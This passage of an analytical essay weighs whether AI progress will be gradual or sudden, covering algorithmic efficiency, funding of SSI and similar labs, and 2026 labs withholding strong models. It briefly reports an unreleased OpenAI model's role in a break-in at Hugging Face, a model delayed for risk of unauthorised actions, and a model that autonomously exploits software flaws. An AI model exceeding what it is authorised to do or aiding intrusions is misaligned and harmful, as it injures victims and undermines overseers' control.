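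The most direct evidence will come from AI research. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. On Christiano's account, this speedup should keep growing in moderate steps, alongside AI companies' sales. If it stays near twofold and then reaches tenfold within a few months, AI research will have seen sudden gains, as mathematics did.

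## Companies that bet on a missing insight

Anthropic and OpenAI made their mathematical advances with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind Claude and GPT. Some researchers think LLMs will never become AGI and that someone must first find a different way for machines to learn. If they are right, AGI won't be an improved version of anything now on sale, so sales of coding assistants are a poor guide to what will come before it.

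In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, which he says most of his colleagues now laugh at. In this scenario, a small team with little computing power finds the right method, and its AI goes from unimpressive to far more capable than humans within days, weeks or months.

### A method that nobody has found

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered design, and he thinks they all run one general learning method. That method must be fairly simple, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes and must also describe the rest of the body. Yet with this same design, without modification, people learned to farm, build computers and fly to the Moon. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying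 the cortex without working out how it learns, so a powerful method exists that nobody has yet put into a machine.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level, using about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. The *AI 2027* scenario estimates millions of person-years for the same progress with LLMs. Byrnes expects this progress to take at most two years, and thinks it might happen within a single training run. The method's arrival date is much less certain. In 2025 he guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away.

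He expects the gap to be small because the two kinds of AI learn differently. An LLM gets near human level quickly by imitating human writing, but it is then unclear how to take it much further. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Any obstacle that could stop it from surpassing people would probably have stopped it earlier, before it was useful for intellectual work. Its builders could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

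Byrnes also argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff needs to name a bottleneck that lets the AI become impressive but then keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

### Why its weak versions would find few buyers

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to reach superintelligence before it is widely used. He argues that it will attract little attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. Its developers would feel little pressure to earn revenue, because their experiments would be cheap. Engineers could spend their time making it much better instead of preparing the current version for customers. He allows that an early version might make money in a niche such as robotics.

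The graded value condition fails here because of competition. A weak brain-like AI might be quite useful in a world without LLMs, but nobody pays for it when a better product is already on sale. Suppose a new method starts at a hundredth of an LLM's ability, on some measure buyers care about, and doubles every three months. It would be worse than the LLM for about 20 months and have no customers in that time. Six months after matching the LLM, it would be four times as good. Sales would begin abruptly even though its builders had measured steady progress throughout.

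LLMs have improved more than Byrnes expected. He had put them in the same category as search engines and programming tools, and doubted that they would become good enough to do research on their own. One hard problem he cited was the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize and the promise of fame. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have been enough either. Seventeen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude. This makes it less likely that LLMs will stall and that another method will be needed for the last step. But if a new method is needed after all, it will have to be more capable before anyone buys it, because it will be competing with better LLMs.

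Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the possible profits are extreme and people could have made the breakthrough years earlier. He lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these do little to weaken Christiano's argument, since few people were investing heavily in luggage or bats.

### What his critics answered

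The researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes's essay, *Foom and Doom 1*, on the Alignment Forum. He thinks Byrnes answers a weak form of Christiano's argument. In his view, the better form is that even if nobody has found the new method yet, an inefficient version will come before the efficient one, and somebody with a very large computer cluster could run it. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research.

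This is the bottleneck Byrnes asked for. The first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and reducing that to the brain's level would take years of work on the algorithms. Greenblatt points out that this work can be slow even when the core idea is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but LLMs still took many years to develop.

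He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly, with ten times the computation raising an AI that matches the top humans by only 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ in ability). Going from skilled human to strongly superhuman ability covers about 5.5 standard deviations, so at that rate it would take roughly 40,000 times as much computation.

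Even a 40,000-fold scale-up might not take long if Byrnes is right that the first version could start from a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The total would be 40 times GPT-4's, and the largest AI companies can now do a training run of about that size. Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up quickly if the data centres built for LLMs still existed. His objection is therefore much weaker if the first version already runs on cheap hardware than if it is inefficient.

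Another reader argued that because natural selection keeps changes that help at once, the brain's method must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. There might be 20 such parts, and researchers who had found half of them would have half-useful machines. Someone else replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually. The argument from evolution shows that useful intermediate versions are possible, but not that researchers will find the parts in an order that produces them.

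For investors, the most important disagreement is whether developers could combine the new method with LLMs. Greenblatt thinks they could, perhaps by also training a brain-like system on large amounts of human writing. Even a weak version might then improve a product that already has customers. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder such a system. An LLM trained on a puzzling remark learns to repeat it in similar situations, whereas a person who hears it asks what it means. Byrnes compares LLMs with the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that this comparison implies LLMs would automate much of human work first, and that the new method would then win by using vast computing power, far more than a project in a basement would have.

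### Safe Superintelligence

Companies that look for new methods test what investors will fund before there is anything to sell. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever was formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and helped build AlexNet. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) describes SSI as a company with one goal, one product and one plan. SSI intended to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first.

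SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product or revenue. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August it had raised $7 billion in all (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*).

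Sutskever thinks that further scaling of current models will bring improvements, but no longer the fundamental advances of the past decade. He thinks their main weakness is that they generalise much worse than people. 余 reports that SSI gave Nvidia an unusual look at its secret research before Nvidia invested, and that Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling. Nvidia also had other reasons to invest, since SSI had mostly used Google's chips and the deal brings a prominent customer over to Nvidia's hardware.

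Sutskever has become less firm about skipping products. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there is value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. He also said that even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, the company would release it gradually.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in SSI, then said he had access to a model he didn't name and called it the year's most important release. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, reports that SSI's product is meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. At the end of August, SSI was two years old, had raised $7 billion and had nothing on sale,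 though its first model was apparently close to release.

If SSI sells that model, it will be selling a precursor after all, in the way Greenblatt expects. A new method can find customers early if it does well at something LLMs do badly, such as learning from each user, even if it is worse at everything else. But investors will already have provided the $7 billion, so SSI won't have needed the sale to pay for the research.

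Other researchers have raised large sums for methods that LLM companies don't rely on. Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wants it to learn from its own experience without human data, which is close to what Byrnes fears. Each raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has hired 43 people (AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*). It isn't clear that Dean's plan depends on a new learning method, but investors again paid before there was a product.

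### What investors are buying

An investor in SSI doesn't have to believe that it will probably succeed. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If success would make SSI worth as much as OpenAI, and failure would make it worth nothing, a chance of success of about one in 39 justifies a $32 billion valuation. If success would make SSI worth ten times as much as OpenAI, a chance of about one in 390 is enough.

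In the earlier example of a missing idea, spending another $50 billion raised the chance of finding it by one percentage point, so the idea had to be worth at least $5 trillion to justify the spending. If the same increase costs $7 billion, the idea has to be worth only $700 billion, little more than half of OpenAI's valuation. Paying to search for an insight is therefore a reasonable gamble when the search is fairly cheap.

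This supports the early funding condition but weakens the inference Christiano draws from it, because SSI's backers provided billions without asking for a weaker system to sell first. The American government funded the atomic bomb in the same way, but it was at war, while SSI's backers are private investors.

The sums are still small for the industry. SSI's $7 billion is a twentieth of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, and Anthropic also had customers. If the decisive system costs $100 billion, investors would have to trust a company without a product much more than they have trusted SSI so far. If it costs as little as Byrnes thinks, its builders may never need investors, and their project won't appear in any list of funding rounds, so we can learn little from venture capital records about the scenario he fears most.

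### Can money buy an insight?

Yudkowsky remarked that core research groups often stop getting faster beyond about 50 people. If 50 researchers cost $2 million each per year, SSI's $7 billion would pay them for 70 years, so most of the money must be for something else. The Nvidia deal makes clear that it is for computing power. Sutskever's remark about research worth scaling fits this, since it implies that SSI already has an idea and needs a large computer to find out how good it is.

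Money can also pay for more groups. If one group has a 5 per cent chance of finding the idea in a given year, and ten groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 40 per cent. In practice the groups would share many assumptions, so the chance would be lower. This sort of spending brings the insight sooner on average, as the steady returns condition requires, but halving the spending lowers the chance of finding the whole insight rather than producing half of one.

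SSI also comes close to a case that Yudkowsky said Christiano's picture ruled out, in which somebody spends $1 billion on the key approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Few people outside the company know what its approach is. If it is new, SSI may already be the first to spend $1 billion on it. Christiano could answer that SSI presumably spent its first $100 million before its first billion and saw the results, but outsiders would still have seen none of them.

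Christiano expects such cases to be rare near the frontier, because the leading projects have already made the easy gains. In an online discussion that followed the 2021 conversations, he added that a new idea is usually worse than the existing technology at first, and that people in large fields tend to notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes that technology. Observers can then track the smooth improvement of both and estimate when the new one will move ahead. One of Byrnes's critics mentioned evidence that fits this view. Mamba, RWKV and other alternatives to the transformer have already attracted attention, though they roughly equal it without clearly surpassing it.

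However, Christiano allowed for one kind of surprise. A private project might put in about 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders would see a jump even though its staff had seen gradual progress. He thought even this was becoming less common. But 20 person-years falls within Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 for the whole distance to superintelligence. If both estimates were right, a single project could take the new method all the way to superintelligence before outsiders heard of it.

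### Where the efficiency of language models came from

The history of LLMs can help us check whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models and more data. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given score about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a nearly threefold gain each year, which sounds like steady improvement.

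Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind this trend. They trained small models with and without each important innovation and compared how much computation each version needed. Ho's trend implied a 22,000-fold gain, but the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total.

Most of the missing gain came from innovations whose advantage increases with the amount of computation. The largest was the change from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, to transformers, which compare all the words in a passage at once. Another was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for these effects, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, nearly nine-tenths of the total when counted in doublings. Their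 summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from using more computation.

Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how a single change can look like years of progress. Suppose transformers are ten times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and a hundred times at 2025 scale. If developers did nothing after 2018 except build larger transformers, Ho's method would record another tenfold improvement in algorithms.

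He roughly estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have brought perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, nearly 600 times as much. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better training data, 2.5 to better use of the chips, and only 5 to better learning algorithms. He chose these guesses to match the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it.

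| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | computation needed for a fixed score, 2012–2023 | falls nearly threefold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | gain from the innovations they tested in small models | less than 10 times in total |
| Byrnes | gain in core learning algorithms since the transformer | about 10 times in total |
| MIRI | computation needed to match an earlier leading model, 2023–2025 | falls 16 to 60 times a year |

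The last row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes improvements made after the main stage of training. A reader objected that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match those models with less computation. The reader expected the figure to be closer to earlier estimates if the two models were excluded.

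These rates matter to the $X/2 argument because a developer who spends half as much six months earlier must also use methods that are six months older. At threefold a year, the earlier system gets the equivalent of about 29 per cent of the later one's computation. At the rates in the MIRI analysis, it gets only 6 to 13 per cent. But even at 6 per cent, the later system effectively has about 17 times as much computation as the earlier one. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much as GPT-3, and people paid for GPT-3. So for LLMs, the earlier system would still be valuable at the highest of these rates.

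The studies support both sides. One idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the gain, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But its advantage was small at first and grew as companies spent more, which is how Christiano expects new ideas to gain value. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations also work best at large scale.

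Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same history. If the core algorithm has improved only tenfold since the transformer, he argues, researchers must get close to the best version of a new method fairly quickly, so a new kind of AI would improve fast. He admits that this is weak evidence. It is weaker still because the transformer became valuable only after years of growing budgets, while his argument requires a new method that is powerful when it is still small.

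### How transformers and reasoning training reached customers

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017. Their larger model, trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, about two points above the previous best. The first version of the transformer was therefore already slightly better than the old method at the task its inventors had chosen, but it changed little outside research at first. Google began using transformers in its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the paper.

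The idea behind the transformer cost little to develop. Google had plenty of money, but a university could have paid for the eight processors used, just as AlexNet had needed only two in 2012. Money mattered later, when companies paid for larger and larger versions and sold some of them as they went. Few investors recognised the transformer's importance in 2017, when doing so could have made them a fortune.

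Reasoning training reached customers much faster. A developer has an LLM write out long chains of steps on problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjusts the model to favour the steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and gave paying customers a preview the same day. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model. According to a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, this training made LLMs able to do advanced mathematics and use software tools.

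OpenAI's o1 was a large gain for the leading project in a field that was already spending billions, which counts against the view that such projects have no big steps left to find. But its method had a clear precursor in 2022, when Google researchers showed that an LLM often answers better when asked to write out its steps. The first version of o1 was also uneven, and people preferred GPT-4o's answers for some kinds of writing. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method, so OpenAI's lead was short.

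Reasoning training could earn money immediately because OpenAI added it to a product that people were already buying. The transformer had no such product and took years to reach its largest market. For a future method, a good early sign would be that its developers can use it to improve an existing LLM. Customers would then probably pay for its early versions, as Greenblatt expects. If the method works only in models trained from scratch, its early versions will have to compete with LLMs on their own.

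## Strong models that laboratories do not sell

OpenAI let paying customers try o1 on the day it announced the model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of their strongest models from ordinary customers for weeks or months, and never offered some others to anyone. A company can still profit from such a model by using it in its own research, which is enough to meet the release condition. But people outside the company may see little of the gradual change that Christiano expected.

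In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype. He thought prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale because they were so hard to turn into products (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He compared Codex only with earlier coding assistants that the public could use, not with "previous generations of prototypes inside OpenAI's lab". He also imagined DeepMind privately using an AI to help build smaller AIs in a dozen experiments, until somebody applied the AI's successor to itself.

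Christiano said of Codex that release decisions would determine only the size of the steps in usefulness. He also claimed that if a prototype could improve itself enormously in a day, a system years earlier could have done the same in a month. This would matter only if somebody ran the slower system, whether or not they sold it.

### Claude Mythos and its public version

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later the company offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so withholding it was the kind of discretionary decision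 Christiano had in mind.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which most users would find as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better. When a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic made a strong model fit for sale by limiting what customers could do with it, as Waymo did by choosing which streets its cars would drive on.

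The public therefore got most of the model's abilities 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. The rest are still restricted. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical research must apply (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The American government also delayed releases. In mid-June it banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing that hostile users could get round the safeguards. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security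 concerns* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July.

### Delays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". OpenAI had come to that conclusion only the night before. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach that level but was safe enough to release with stronger safeguards. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public that month.

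On 28 September OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

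OpenAI also paused some of its training, for two weeks in the summer and again in September. Pausing training narrows the gap between internal and public models if the company keeps releasing, while delaying releases widens it if training continues.

Yudkowsky had suggested that operators might hide a powerful AI to avoid unwelcome attention. With Mythos Preview and Astra, the companies instead published detailed accounts of what the models could do before most people could use them. They said less about some other models. Fortune (2026) reported that a model that OpenAI never named or released had played a key role in a July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

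### How many months ahead

The table gives the gap between the first known date of a model inside its company and its general release.

| Model | Inside the company | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June, in the form of Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | by 26 June | 9 July | at least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 7 August | September | at least 3 weeks |
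| Anthropic's "Model 2" | by 14 August | none planned | no end date |
| OpenAI's model for the 372 mathematical results | by 6 October | not by 24 November | at least 7 weeks |

Only the first row measures a whole gap, because the other models were in use for an unknown time before anyone outside the laboratories heard of them. Gaps of several months go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released about seven months later. When OpenAI announced its IMO result in July 2025, it said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

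Anthropic has found Model 2 useful internally but has no plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models "heavily" for coding, for longer tasks and to generate data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the description "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". In mid-August, Anthropic's best disclosed model was therefore only moderately ahead of what it sold.

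Three months later the gap seemed larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

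An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models. But "far more powerful" can't be converted into a lead in months, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to speak to a reporter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is firmer evidence, because anyone can check it. It came from an internal version of Claude less than two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. It doesn't show how large the gap is, though, because a mathematician guided the work and nobody has published a comparable attempt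 with the public model.

### Reasons to hold back

Both companies gave misuse as their main reason. In one test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many computers stay unrepaired for days or weeks after a flaw is announced, so a tool this fast would help attackers a great deal. A company that sold it without safeguards would also risk lawsuits and new government bans.

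Strong models can also be expensive to run. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still wasn't sure it had enough computers to meet demand. The company planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had more capacity.

Another worry is that a rival can copy a model by collecting its answers and training its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to do this, and requests to Fable 5 that look like distillation go to the older model instead. A model that stays inside the company is much harder to copy this way.

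The value of private use is harder to estimate. A developer can sell a model and still use it for research, so private use is a reason to withhold the model only if computers are scarce or if rivals would gain from having it too. Both are partly true now. The same chips can answer customers or run experiments, and rivals could use a purchased model to speed up their own work. As AI takes on more of the research, an hour of a strong model's time may become worth more to its developer than any customer would pay. Companies would then have a commercial reason to keep their best models to themselves, even if they had no safety concerns. Model 2 isn't a clear example of this, because Anthropic described it as an experiment rather than a product it had decided to keep.

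### Reasons to release

If a new model would have raised Anthropic's sales by a tenth from their October rate of $81 billion a year, a 15-week delay would cost the company about $2.3 billion in sales. Anthropic could easily cover that once with its cash, but its spending commitments would make it much harder to give up such sales year after year. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

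Rivals add to the pressure. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, but the same can happen with releases. If one company withholds a model and another sells a similar one, the first loses the income and the public still gets access to similar abilities.

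In August, OpenAI paused some of its work a few days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour.

Models with freely downloadable weights set a looser limit on how long a company can keep a model's abilities to itself. The best of them are some months behind the leading companies' products. Withholding a model for a month keeps its abilities from most people, but after two years anyone may be able to download something similar. This limit doesn't hold if the company keeps improving its internal model faster than open models do.

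### Small steps inside, large steps outside

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the recent trend for public models. If the company releases its latest model every three months, each release improves on the last by 3.5 points. If every release comes 15 weeks late, the improvements stay the same size, but customers are always about four points behind the staff. Skipping releases makes the improvements larger. After a year without a release, customers would get 14 points at once, although the staff had seen steady progress.

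By AI Impacts' measure, even this wouldn't be a discontinuity. The old public trend implied a gain of 14 points over that year, so the release only brings the public record back to the trend. The public record gets ahead of the trend only if progress inside the company has sped up. At twice the old rate, the release would bring 28 points and put the public record one year ahead. For a discontinuity of ten years, the company would have to make eleven years of progress in one year. Secrecy can therefore make progress look sudden, but it can't by itself produce a lead like the one in Go.

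Faster progress and secrecy could easily happen at the same time, though. If strong internal models speed up research, a company may improve its models fastest when it releases the fewest. At twice the old rate, the same 15-week delay leaves customers eight points behind instead of four. If only one company held back, customers could buy from its competitors, so the public would see a large step only if all the leading companies withheld their best models or if the one that did was well ahead of the rest.

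Progress inside the companies may not be smooth either. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, with gains above its previous trend. It attributed those gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Model 2 was a smaller step, but Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Its staff might therefore have trouble telling a moderate step from a large one.

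When progress inside a laboratory comes in small steps, the benefits of a slow takeoff go mostly to insiders. A model like Model 2 gives the laboratory the early warning and safety testing that Alexander hoped for, but a government gets a warning only if the company tells it. After the June ban, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. That promise doesn't clearly cover a model the company never intends to release.

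An unreleased model can also affect people without access to it. Mathematicians learned what the internal models could do when they saw finished proofs, and Hugging Face found out through a break-in. Some people in the industry want companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would benefit from each improvement but could judge the underlying model only by the products the company chose to sell.
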